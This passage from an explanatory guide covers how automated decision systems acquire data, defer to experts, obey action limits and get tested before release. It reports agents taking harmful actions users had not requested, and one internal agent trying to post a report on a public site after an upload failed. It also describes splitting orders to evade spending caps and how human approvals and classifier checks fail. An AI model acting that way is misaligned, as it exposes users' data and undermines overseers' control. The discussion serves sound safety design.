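If the bank first chooses the more accurate model and then looks for helpful information, it will pick the transaction model with the account history, for a total of 1.7. If it compares all six combinations, it will instead pick the security model with the device report, for a total of 1.3. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, for a given expert, a source is worth buying only if it lowers the expected loss by more than its fee. The device report does this for the security model but not for the transaction model.

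Training the choice of expert and the choice of source separately can also go wrong, even with unlimited data. One natural method gives each choice a smooth loss and multiplies the two losses. In an example from Montreuil and colleagues, expert 1 has a cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is therefore expert 1 without extra information. But with one common smooth loss, training ranks each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two costs. That gives 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2, so the system chooses expert 2, because expert 1's high cost with extra information counts against it even though the system should never acquire that information.

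Their own method estimates each combination's error rate from the error rate of a reference expert who works without extra information. Suppose a combination is wrong 10% of the time when the reference expert is right and 60% of the time when the reference expert is wrong. If the reference expert is wrong in 20% of cases, the combination's error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The method makes good use of incomplete training data because the developers know whether the reference expert was right in every labelled case, including those where nobody obtained the extra information.

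The gains in the experiments were small. The average loss including fees was 0.576 when checking factual claims and 0.253 when detecting fraud, compared with 0.584 and 0.258 for a standard way of training on all combinations. The "experts" in these tests were computer models, so the results don't show how well the method would predict what a human reviewer would do with a device report.

The method also chooses the expert before the information arrives, so it cannot use the eye clinic's best plan, which is to scan everyone and send only patients with positive scans to the expert. For a patient at 5%, that plan has an expected loss of 2.7175. The method could choose the expert alone, with an expected loss of 2.975, or an automatic rule based on the scan, with an expected loss of 2.95.

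A system can use an expert's opinion as information. Pugnana and colleagues' learning to ask takes this approach, as does *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), in which the system learns to correct an expert's answer. One of the paper's examples is a weather model whose forecasts are consistently too high. Suppose the model's average squared error is 10 before correction and 1 after, while the system's own forecast has an error of 6. If there is a fee of 2 for asking the model, it is worth asking only if the system can correct the answer.

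But the system takes time to learn the correction, and early mistakes can make a useful expert seem not worth consulting. It therefore keeps consulting experts who might still prove worthwhile, much as Jarrett and colleagues' system called its senior expert often at first. A designer running a pilot could do something similar by using each source a minimum number of times before deciding whether to drop it.

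### Language models that order tests

A language model can choose questions and tests without special training. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, tested this on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with a two- or three-sentence description. The model or doctor can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what was asked for. If the file doesn't include the result of a requested test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one. Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a doctor's visit, and tests cost what a large American health system charges for them.

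The researchers also built MAI-DxO, a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work.

| Who diagnoses | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
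|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

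Moving from MAI-DxO with a budget to MAI-DxO with several panels adds about $4,800 per case and 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, or roughly $85,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the loss from a wrong diagnosis, which the benchmark doesn't measure. *ActiveMedAgent* reports the cost per correct diagnosis, which is total spending divided by the number of correct answers. This measure can also mislead, because a system that orders nothing and guesses right only once has a cost of zero per correct diagnosis.

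The comparison with doctors is less impressive than it looks. The doctors were all generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and the researchers barred them from search engines because the published answers are online. The doctors also attempted only the 56 most recent cases. For a designer, the main objection is that the benchmark contains no healthy patients. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives or establish how the system would perform on everyday complaints. In an ordinary clinic, a system that always looks for a rare disease could do great harm through unnecessary tests.

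Later work has trained models specifically for this task. *MedAction* (2026) reports results on 100 hard cases, with tests priced from US Medicare's fee schedules. Training raised a model's accuracy from 46% to 70%, while its average spending on tests rose from $841 to $1,011. That is about $709 for each extra correct diagnosis. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 62% and spent an average of $1,162. The cases and prices differ from Microsoft's, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

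### What the benchmarks measure

A model can reach the right diagnosis after a poor investigation. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) therefore includes 3,318 criteria written by physicians for the examinations and reasoning that a case requires. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and make the steps a requirement for passing. Clinicians wrote 333 cases, each with topics to ask about and tests or other actions to complete. To pass, a model has to cover all of them, respect any limits on its actions and give the right diagnosis, usually within 32 steps.

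None of the 31 models passed as many as 30% of cases. Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases, but completed all the required actions in 44.1% and passed 29.4%. Allowing more steps did not reliably help. On a sample of 50 cases, removing the step limit raised the pass rates of three leading models by 4 to 8 percentage points, or two to four cases each, but the rates did not rise steadily as the limit increased.

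The pass mark is strict. A typical case has four topics and five required actions, so a model that completed each of the nine 90% of the time, independently, would complete all nine in 39% of cases. A model that takes a sound shortcut also fails, so the low pass rates don't show that most of the investigations were dangerous. But they do mean that diagnostic accuracy is a poor guide to whether a system asks about the right things, which matters to a clinic that would have to justify its records.

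Asking for information is also a separate skill from using it. DeepSeek-v4-pro was right in 63.9% of cases when it received the patient's details at the start, but in only 29.4% when it had to obtain them in conversation. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 percentage points better in conversation. The accuracy a supplier reports on complete case files is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will perform when it has to gather the facts itself.

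Another objection is that many test cases make the diagnosis easier than it was at the time. Developers often base them on discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, studied this using 27,489 emergency admissions from one American centre. Four language models diagnosed the same cases correctly 25.4% of the time from information available when the patient arrived, 39.7% from a typical benchmark summary and 45.3% from the history in the discharge summary. Removing the names of diagnoses did not close the gap.

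Hindsight may not explain the whole gap, because the summaries also contain information a doctor could have learned by talking to the patient on arrival. Six models that ordered their own tests scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher with benchmark summaries than with arrival information, but their ranking barely changed. A buyer can therefore still use such scores to compare products, although they don't reliably show how accurate a product would be in a clinic.

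Invented test results cause the opposite problem, since a system could order a sensible test and learn too little from it. Microsoft's physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and found none that gave the diagnosis away. But when Zhu and colleagues tested similar gatekeepers built on smaller models, the invented laboratory results contained much less diagnostic information than real ones.

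In the same study, one model made almost no use of laboratory results, as it was right in 20.7% of cases with real results and 19.6% with none. A designer can check for this by withholding the results from the system in some past cases. If the system's decisions stay the same, the tests have no value to it, and the organisation should stop ordering them for the system's benefit.

### Writing the specification

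A specification for data acquisition should have at least six entries. The table lists them for the eye clinic's scan and for a bank that texts a cardholder about a suspicious payment.

| Entry | Retinal scan | Text to a cardholder |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Probability of disease from 1.8% to 6.3%, or from 16.9% to 62.8% | Fraud risk between the bank's cut-offs for approving and blocking |
| Cost | 1, including the patient's time | The price of a text and the customer's wait at the till |
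| Consent | The patient agrees after hearing what each result would lead to | The customer agreed to security texts when opening the account |
| Limit on repeats | One more scan if the image is unreadable | One reminder after five minutes |
| Refusal or silence | The expert reviews the existing photographs | An employee phones while the bank holds the payment |
| Stopping rule | Stop after one readable scan, or if none is possible within two weeks | Stop at the first clear reply, or after 15 minutes |

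The rule for when to scan a patient should depend on whether the result could change the action. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would send the wrong patients for scans, because the model is more uncertain about a patient at 10% than one at 5%, yet the patient at 10% should go straight to the expert. The rule also has to change when the other available actions change. If the expert is on holiday, the clinic should scan some patients whom she would otherwise have seen at once.

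The cost of acquiring data has to be in the same units as the losses and include the burden on the person. If the clinic's manager counts only the price of the scan, the system's decisions will not account for a half-day journey to the scanner.

Consent to collect one kind of information doesn't cover other kinds. A patient who lets a clinic scan her eye hasn't agreed to let it fetch her psychiatric records. The specification should list each source separately and state whether someone can refuse access to it and still receive the service. Utah's system for renewing prescriptions, for example, has to address access to patients' health records.

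A limit on repeats prevents the clinic from scanning until it gets the answer it wants. If each scan independently detects 80% of disease, a sick patient who has three scans has a 49% chance of at least one false negative. A system that stops at the first negative result would discharge almost half of these patients. A second scan is reasonable if the first image was unreadable, but if the clinic repeats a readable scan, it should use both results to recalculate the probability of disease.

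The system needs a planned action for patients who refuse a test or don't respond, because they can cancel its benefit. For the patient at 5% risk, scanning first lowers the expected loss by about 0.26 compared with asking the expert immediately. But if patients who miss their scan drop out of the system, each has an expected loss of 5, and scanning first becomes the worse option when more than about 11% of patients drop out. Sending the no-shows' photographs to the expert limits their expected loss to 2.975. These figures assume that no-shows have the same risk as everyone else, which a designer should check.

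Refusing a request for data should not automatically count against the person. A loan applicant may have good reasons not to hand over a year of bank statements, and if refusing always leads to a declined loan, consent means little. The system could instead decide with the facts it has or pass the case to an underwriter.

The stopping rule needs a deadline as well as a comparison of value and cost. Otherwise, the system may keep finding one more question worth asking. The system also needs a final action, such as deferral, for cases that are still unclear at the deadline.

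### Delay, over-testing and unequal burdens

Even a cheap test can do harm by delaying treatment. Suppose each week of delay adds a loss of 2 for an eye patient who has the disease. For a patient with a 5% chance of having it, a four-week wait for the scan adds about 0.4 to the expected loss, which is more than the scan would otherwise reduce it. The designer should use actual waiting times, including the time to read the result, and disable the action when the queue gets too long.

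A system is likely to over-test if it faces no penalty for ordering tests. In theory, free information never raises the expected loss of a perfect decision-maker, who can always ignore it, so a system without a penalty will order every test. But real decision-makers act on false alarms, which become more likely with each added test. A healthy person who has ten independent tests, each with a specificity of 95%, has a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

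A system can also learn to over-test by imitating people. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* (2026) cites evidence that American doctors order significantly more laboratory tests and specialised imaging per patient visit than doctors in Britain or Germany. A model trained to imitate American doctors would probably order more tests than a British hospital needs.

Fetching records can threaten privacy because it is so easy. A lender can retrieve two years of transactions as easily as one payslip, and the transactions may reveal an applicant's religion or illnesses. By the value-of-information test, which is a useful minimum standard, the system has no reason to fetch a record for a decision if nothing the record might contain could change that decision. Information that the organisation wants only for evaluating the system needs a separate justification.

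Extra requests often fall on the people the organisation knows least about. Suppose a lender's system asks 40% of recent immigrants for more documents, but only 10% of other applicants. If a fifth of those asked give up, the lender loses 8% of the immigrants and 2% of everyone else without refusing any of them, so an audit of refusals would not detect the difference. The lender should record requests and abandoned applications for each group, and look for a less demanding source, such as a credit record from the applicant's previous country.

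The cost of the same test also varies between people. If a patient lives three hours from the scanner, the scan may cost 3 instead of 1. At a 5% risk, the scan is worth only 1.26, so the clinic should ask the expert to review the photographs immediately. If the system used the average cost for everyone, it would send this patient for the scan anyway.

### Data missing for a reason

A system that learns from past records can misjudge what a test result means. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* points out that clinical records often lack a test result because a clinician decided the patient didn't need the test. The patients who had the test therefore differ from those who didn't.

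Suppose the clinic's doctors used to order scans only for patients who looked ill, and 30% of those patients had the disease. A positive scan in the old records then means a 77% chance of disease. If the new system offers the same scan to patients with a 1% risk, a positive scan means only a 7.5% chance. A system that learned the 77% figure from the records would send patients with positive scans straight to hospital, although the expert should see these low-risk patients first.

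A blank entry can mislead in the opposite direction. In the old records, "no scan" often meant that a doctor had examined the patient and found nothing worrying. If the new system runs before any doctor sees the patient, a blank no longer reflects a doctor's judgment, but the model may still treat it as a sign of low risk.

Developers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of patients doctors rarely tested. If one in four patients of some kind had a scan, each scanned patient counts four times. This works only if the records include the factors that led doctors to test some patients and not others, and it cannot help with kinds of patients doctors never tested. For those, the clinic could offer scans to a random sample, with consent. From the day the system starts, the clinic should also replace the blank with a reason such as "not offered", "refused", "did not attend"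 or "unreadable".

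## Limiting what the system can do

A stopping rule limits how long a system can gather data. The system's other actions need limits too, and a team that knows how each action could cause harm can choose between several kinds of limits.

### Kinds of limit

The simplest way to limit a system is to leave an action out of the ones it can choose. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ran chillers, the machines that cool water for air conditioning in large buildings. The developers did not let it choose the order in which the chillers start and stop, because that order can change only every few weeks, while most of the system's other actions take effect within minutes. Utah's system for renewing prescriptions is similarly limited to a list of permitted drugs.

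A cap limits the size or rate of an action. In the same buildings, chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Designers often need to cap the total as well as each action. If a system may refund up to €100 per request without approval, a customer who asks ten times can get €1,000.

Other actions are safe only under stated conditions. Some cooling plants can chill water without running their compressors when it is cold enough outside. The settings for this mode don't apply in hot weather, so the plant doesn't use them then.

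A system can also prepare an action and wait for a person's approval. For example, a company might let software place small orders but require a manager to approve large ones. The designer can make the system use a less drastic action first when one exists, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it. Lee and colleagues point out that being able to reverse a decision has little practical value if experts then have to redo the whole analysis.

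Finally, the system needs a safe default for when it fails or nobody answers. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. If the water in a storage tank gets too hot or too cold, the factory's ordinary control rules take over until the temperature is back in range. Doing nothing would be a poor default because the factory would gradually lose its heat.

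### Penalties and hard limits

A system may still choose a penalized action, such as the AI Clinician's hazardous doses, if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. A hard limit removes the action regardless of the expected gain.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a working paper on AI agents, gives a small example. A safe action earns nothing. A risky one earns G, except that with probability ε it breaks a rule and incurs a penalty of M. A system that maximises its expected reward takes the risk when:

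(1 − ε)G − εM > 0

ε < G/(G + M)

If the reward G is 10 and the penalty M is 1,000, the system takes the risk whenever the chance of breaking the rule is below about 1%. At 0.5%, the expected reward is 9.95 − 5 = 4.95, so the system takes the risk, and in 10,000 such decisions it would break the rule about 50 times. Raising the penalty to 100,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.01%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

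Such a trade can be reasonable. The eye clinic accepts some missed cases because referring everybody would also do harm. A penalty is the wrong tool when nobody has the authority to make the trade, as with a legal ban, or when the system's probabilities are unreliable. If the true chance in the example were 5%, the expected reward would be −40.5, but a system still estimating 0.5% would take the risk anyway. Penalties are also hard to set, and Luo and colleagues found it very difficult to get specific values for them.

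A hard limit can guarantee only what the system directly controls. The cooling system could always obey a limit on a setting, but it had to predict whether a later sensor reading would stay within bounds. It therefore added a margin for uncertainty and discarded an action if:

predicted reading + α × uncertainty > limit

Suppose the water must stay below 10°C, the system predicts 9.2°C with an uncertainty of 0.5°C, and α, the multiplier on the uncertainty, is 2. Adding twice the uncertainty to the prediction gives 10.2°C, so the system discards the action. An action that passes this check can still make the water too warm if the prediction is badly wrong.

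A system can also keep an average within its limit while individual readings exceed it. For example, a reactor with an average temperature of 80°C might spend ten minutes at 120°C. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes limits that hold on average from limits that hold at every step. Industrial processes typically need the stricter kind, even while the system is still learning, but standard methods mostly provide the weaker kind.

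### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling equipment in data centres. Managers decided whether to follow the recommendations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), and the cooling systems used about 40% less energy.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains why this arrangement changed. Operators had learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018, the AI directly controlled cooling in several data centres.

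Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It then chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety limits. The company listed eight safety mechanisms:

- The system rejected actions when it had low confidence in them.
- Software checked each chosen action twice, once against limits set by the operators and again in the data centre's own control system.
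- The cloud software and the equipment stayed in constant communication.
- Continuous monitoring looked for breaches of the limits.
- After a breach, control passed automatically to a neutral state.
- The handover was gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
- Conventional rules were ready to take over.
- Operators could override the AI at any time.

The second check was valuable because it ran outside the AI system. If a fault in the cloud produced a dangerous setting, the local controller could still reject it, provided its own limits covered the case.

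The energy saving grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. These are Google's own figures, and they compare energy use per unit of cooling with past performance, so other improvements may have contributed. They also use a different measure from the earlier 40% figure. Google had restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for greater safety, and planned to widen the range later.

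*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because Google may have used a related method called predictive control. The limits would work the same way with either method, since they apply to the settings the system chooses.

### Later industrial systems

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, adapted the method for two sites: a university, and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and Trane's conventional rules. After adjustment for weather and demand, the AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Alternating days gives better evidence than a comparison with past years, but the trials covered only two sites in mild seasons. The savings were smaller when heat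 and demand were high, probably because the AI has few choices when equipment is running near full capacity.

The system had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted, at times leaving the system with no permitted action. The team found other needless limits by noticing that Trane's rules had led to actions the AI was forbidden to take. Designers elsewhere can likewise check experts' past decisions against the proposed limits and investigate every decision the limits would have blocked.

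In the Darmstadt factory, the AI had three options for each of four devices, or 81 combinations. Software also removed the option of switching off a heat-and-power unit before it had run for three hours. Lademann and colleagues compared the AI with the factory's usual rules in a 90-day simulation and in three-day tests on the real equipment.

| Result | Rules, simulated | AI, simulated | Rules, real | AI, real |
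|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from the target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The AI ran stably on the real equipment, but it cost more than the rule-based controller and supplied heat less reliably. It never used the second heat-and-power unit, and it kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging. Limits can keep a controller away from dangerous settings, but they don't ensure that its other choices are good. The test lasted only three days and the starting temperatures differed, so it is uncertain how much worse the AI performed.

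AI decision systems remain rare in safety-critical plants, according to *DEPLOY-RL* (2026). The paper considers three options for a trained controller: deploy it, keep conventional control, or reject it. Wrongly deploying a controller can cause accidents, whereas holding it back only leaves the plant under conventional control. The proposed method therefore limits the probability of a wrong deployment.

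### Action specifications for agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools. It writes a structured request, for example to order 20 chairs from a named supplier, and ordinary software carries it out. The agent's action space is therefore every tool it can call, with every input the tool accepts.

Allowing one general tool can make the other limits pointless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had created rules letting it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules let it run any Python program, and so, in practice, almost any command. In some sessions in 2026, agents took harmful actions that users had not explicitly requested.

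SARC stands for state, action space, reward and constraints. Besanson proposes that designers specify all four before an agent runs. The action space lists each tool, the inputs it accepts, the cost of using it and the longest permitted sequence of actions. The constraints come in three classes, which the paper's simulated purchasing task illustrates:

| Class | Example | When software checks it | Response |
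|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | No order above €50,000 without approval | Before the order | Block it or ask a person |
| Soft | Spending over 24 hours should stay below €475,000 | After each order | Slow down later orders |
| Escalation | A person must review first-time suppliers | Before the order | Hold it for review |

The specification also records where each constraint comes from, such as a law or a contract. In a separate example based on the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, a manager has ten minutes to decide on an order of €50,000 or more. If nobody answers, the system refuses the order. If the manager changes the order, the software checks it again.

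Like Lee and colleagues, Besanson warns against relying on written instructions alone to enforce a hard constraint. A payment tool that refuses large orders will do so whatever the agent writes. But the agent could split a €60,000 order into two of €30,000, so the designer would also need to limit the total spent with each supplier.

Besanson tested the design on 50 simulated runs of 1,000 orders each. The simulated agent's goal was to spend as much as possible, which gave it a strong incentive to break the limits. Checking orders only afterwards let through an average of 26.8 forbidden orders per run, while SARC and two simpler systems that checked orders in advance let through none. SARC had about 89% fewer breaches of the spending limit than the better-equipped of the two simpler systems, but only because it slowed down later orders, which Besanson acknowledges the simpler system could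 also do.

The result of zero forbidden orders depends on perfect checks. When the checks missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, 3.66 forbidden orders per run got through. The simulation supports checking actions before they happen, but it cannot show how well SARC would work in a real purchasing department.

### One failed condition blocks the action

*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) proposes a stricter rule called Right-to-Act. The designer lists conditions for an action, and the system acts only if all of them hold. Otherwise it defers the case, escalates it or asks for information.

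Lavi gives the example of an online platform deciding whether to suspend an account for abuse. Suppose the platform adds up five signals and suspends the account if the total reaches 0.8. Repeated flags, similarity to known abuse and the model's confidence count for 0.25 each, past suspicious activity for 0.15, and a check of the wider context for 0.10. An account with every signal except the context check scores 0.90, so the platform suspends it, even if a hacker was using the owner's device. Under Right-to-Act, the missing check would block the suspension.

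Lavi proves that a weighted score cannot guarantee such a veto if the other signals can reach the threshold by themselves. A designer could prevent this by choosing suitable weights. For example, if the context check counted for 0.3 and the other signals for 0.7 in total, no account could reach the 0.8 threshold without the check. Lavi accepts that such a score works as a hard constraint. Writing required conditions separately is still safer, because someone who later adjusts the weights could otherwise remove the veto without noticing.

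Lavi's evidence for Right-to-Act is this proof and the hypothetical account, with no experiment. Lavi leaves the choice of conditions to the designer, but a condition such as "enough context" is hard to turn into a reliable yes-or-no test. Errors also accumulate across conditions. If each of ten conditions wrongly fails for 2% of good actions, independently of the others, the rule blocks about 18% of good actions.

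### Too many approvals

If a system needs approval for every action, people stop reading the requests, so the requirement is less safe than it looks. Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests to run individual actions. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful.

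Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so reducing the number of requests would not be enough. Asking about larger decisions instead may help. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests they read the plans, although they may have objected to the approach rather than to a danger.

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks risky ones. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Besanson advises against using another language model as a runtime check, because it brings back the unpredictability that the check is supposed to control. These positions are easier to reconcile if fixed rules cover whatever software can test exactly, such as an amount or a destination, and a classifier covers the rest. A classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands should not be the only protection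 against a disaster, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

There must also be enough reviewers to handle the approval requests. In Besanson's simulation, two reviewers took six minutes per request on average and were busy about 42% of the time. The paper's queueing formula gives an average wait of just over a minute. If the number of requests doubled, the average wait would rise to about 14 minutes, assuming none expired. With a ten-minute deadline, the system would then refuse many legitimate orders because no reviewer had reached them in time.

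### Too few actions

A system with too few permitted actions can get stuck, as the cooling system did when its limits conflicted. An agent may instead try to work around the obstacle. When one of Anthropic's internal agents failed to upload a report to a company drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and referred the decision to the user. A list of forbidden actions might not have included this route, so listing the permitted destinations is safer for sensitive data.

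The designer should leave the system at least one useful action in every situation. For example, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The organisation should also record what each limit blocks and have an expert review a sample, because customers may never complain about a good action the system was not allowed to take.

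## Testing, releasing in stages and revising

Even when designers carefully limit what a system may do, they are still guessing how often each action will go wrong. They can first check these guesses on old records with little effort, then gradually let the system affect real cases. Utah, for example, is releasing its prescription-renewal system in phases.

### Five tests in order

| Test | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
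|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The system processes past cases | Whether its probabilities are calibrated, and how often it would take each action | What would have followed from actions nobody took |
| Silent running | The system processes current cases, but nobody sees its output | Whether it works on live data, and how often it disagrees with current practice | How experts respond to its advice |
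| Review before the action | An expert has to approve each action | Which actions experts reject, and how the advice changes their decisions | Whether the system is safe without them |
| Review afterwards | The system acts, and an expert soon checks every case | How often direct decisions do harm | Whether the results will last |
| Sampling | The system acts, and an expert checks a random sample | Whether performance is changing | Whether very rare harm occurs |

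Running a system silently on live cases can expose faults that replaying old records misses. An old record may list a blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, but on the ward the result arrives two hours later, after the system has made its decision.

The biggest step is from review before an action to review afterwards, because mistakes then reach people. This step is safest if the reviewer can still undo the mistakes. For example, if the eye clinic's expert checks every discharge within two days, she can call a patient back before the disease gets worse. An action that does little harm, such as sending a reminder, can go from silent running to sampling much sooner.

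A new version of the software should go back at least to silent running. Caetano and colleagues point out that an error in an automated system can reach every customer at once, rather than only the customers of one employee. In January 2016, a faulty Google update to Nest thermostats reportedly drained many of their batteries and left people unable to turn on their heating. A system also needs new tests when it moves to a new hospital or a new type of camera, because its old results may not apply there.

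### Why replay is not enough

A model's accuracy does not predict how well an expert will do with its help. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 850. If she corrects 40 of the model's 100 errors and wrongly overrules it in 20 other cases, the two together are right in 920. If she corrects only 10 errors and wrongly overrules it in 60 other cases, they are right in 850, which is no better than she does alone. Replay and silent running give the same results in both situations. To measure whether the advice helps, the designer can show it on a random half of the cases during the review stage and compare the decisions made with and without it.

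Past records are also a poor guide to actions that people rarely took. Caetano and colleagues describe a system from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, to help a hospital decide whom to admit. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma, which puzzled its developers, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors recognised that fewer of these patients had died because hospitals had admitted them immediately and watched them closely.

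The prediction would have looked correct on a replay, because it accurately described patients who received that care. But sending asthmatic patients home because of it could have killed some of them. Even if the records had included 20 asthmatic patients who went home and survived, the true death rate could still have been as high as 14%, and doctors would probably have chosen the healthiest patients to send home.

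### Decisions that hide their own errors

A lender that declines an applicant never finds out whether he would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a "label", the outcome a model has to predict. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where the records show reoffending only for defendants a judge released before trial. A similar problem in medicine has an older name, verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), it can distort estimates of a test's accuracy when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients.

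Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 70 of them default. If it had approved everyone, the default rate would have been between 7% (if all 300 declined applicants had repaid) and 37% (if none had). *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the same kind of range for the average loss in the worst cases. It also ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost, so an organisation can decide where to collect more data first.

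A model's error can prevent the collection of the data needed to correct it. If a lender's model overestimates the risk of lending to people who have recently moved to the country, the lender declines them and never learns whether they would have repaid.

A developer might try to fill the gap by assuming that declined applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same score. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that the human decision-maker may have seen information that isn't in the data. Suppose 100 applicants have the same low score, and an underwriter approves only the 20 who show her a letter from a new employer. If 10% of these default, the developer may conclude that the whole group is a good risk. If 40% of the other 80 would have defaulted, the group's true default rate is 34%.

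Fairness audits have the same weakness when they compare only the people a lender accepted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that approval rates, unlike default rates, don't depend on the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, so a lender can compare them between groups from the first day. A difference in approval rates suggests where to look for the missing outcomes, though it doesn't prove the lender is unfair.

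### Random audits and randomised exceptions

The right way to learn an unobserved outcome depends on whether that outcome already exists. A patient the eye clinic discharged either has the disease or doesn't, so the clinic can find out by examining her. A declined applicant has no loan to repay, so the lender can learn whether he would repay only by lending him money.

In a random audit, an expert examines a random sample of the cases that the system settled. In a randomised exception, the organisation reverses the system's decision for a small random sample and waits to see what happens. If a lender approves n randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally decline, and a share p of them default, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

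margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a default rate of 30%, lending to 100 applicants gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Halving that to about 4.5 takes four times as many loans, or 400.

Whether 100 is enough depends on what the lender has to decide. Suppose it earns €300 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €2,000 on a default. It breaks even at a default rate of 300/2,300, or 13%. If 30 of the 100 applicants default, the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%, so the lender was right to decline them. The experiment would cost it €39,000. If only 15 default, the range is about 8% to 22%, and the lender still doesn't know whether these applicants are worth accepting. Some doubt would remain even if it made 400 loans and 15% defaulted.

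The sample has to include cases that the system would normally reject. Randomising only among borderline applicants shows nothing about the rest. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that screen their own possible actions, recommends auditing rejected cases at a known rate that doesn't depend on the model's scores. A lender can also sample some groups more often than others if it records each applicant's chance of selection and weights the results to correct for the difference. The lender should not let employees pick the exceptions, because they will choose the applicants who look most promising.

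Insurers looking for fraud have the same difficulty in reverse, because they learn the truth only about claims they investigate. An insurer that investigates only the most suspicious claims may never discover a new type of fraud that its model rates as harmless. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes a randomised alternative that still favours suspicious claims but sometimes selects others.

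### When exceptions are acceptable

A randomised exception gives somebody a decision that looks wrong on current evidence, mainly to benefit later applicants. It is easiest to defend if the person asked for what it provides and could recover from the worst likely result. A bill extension for a customer the rules exclude meets both conditions. A loan is harder to justify, because a default can leave the borrower with debts and a damaged credit record. The lender could reduce the harm by keeping these loans small and charging no default fees, but the results would then apply only to loans with those terms.

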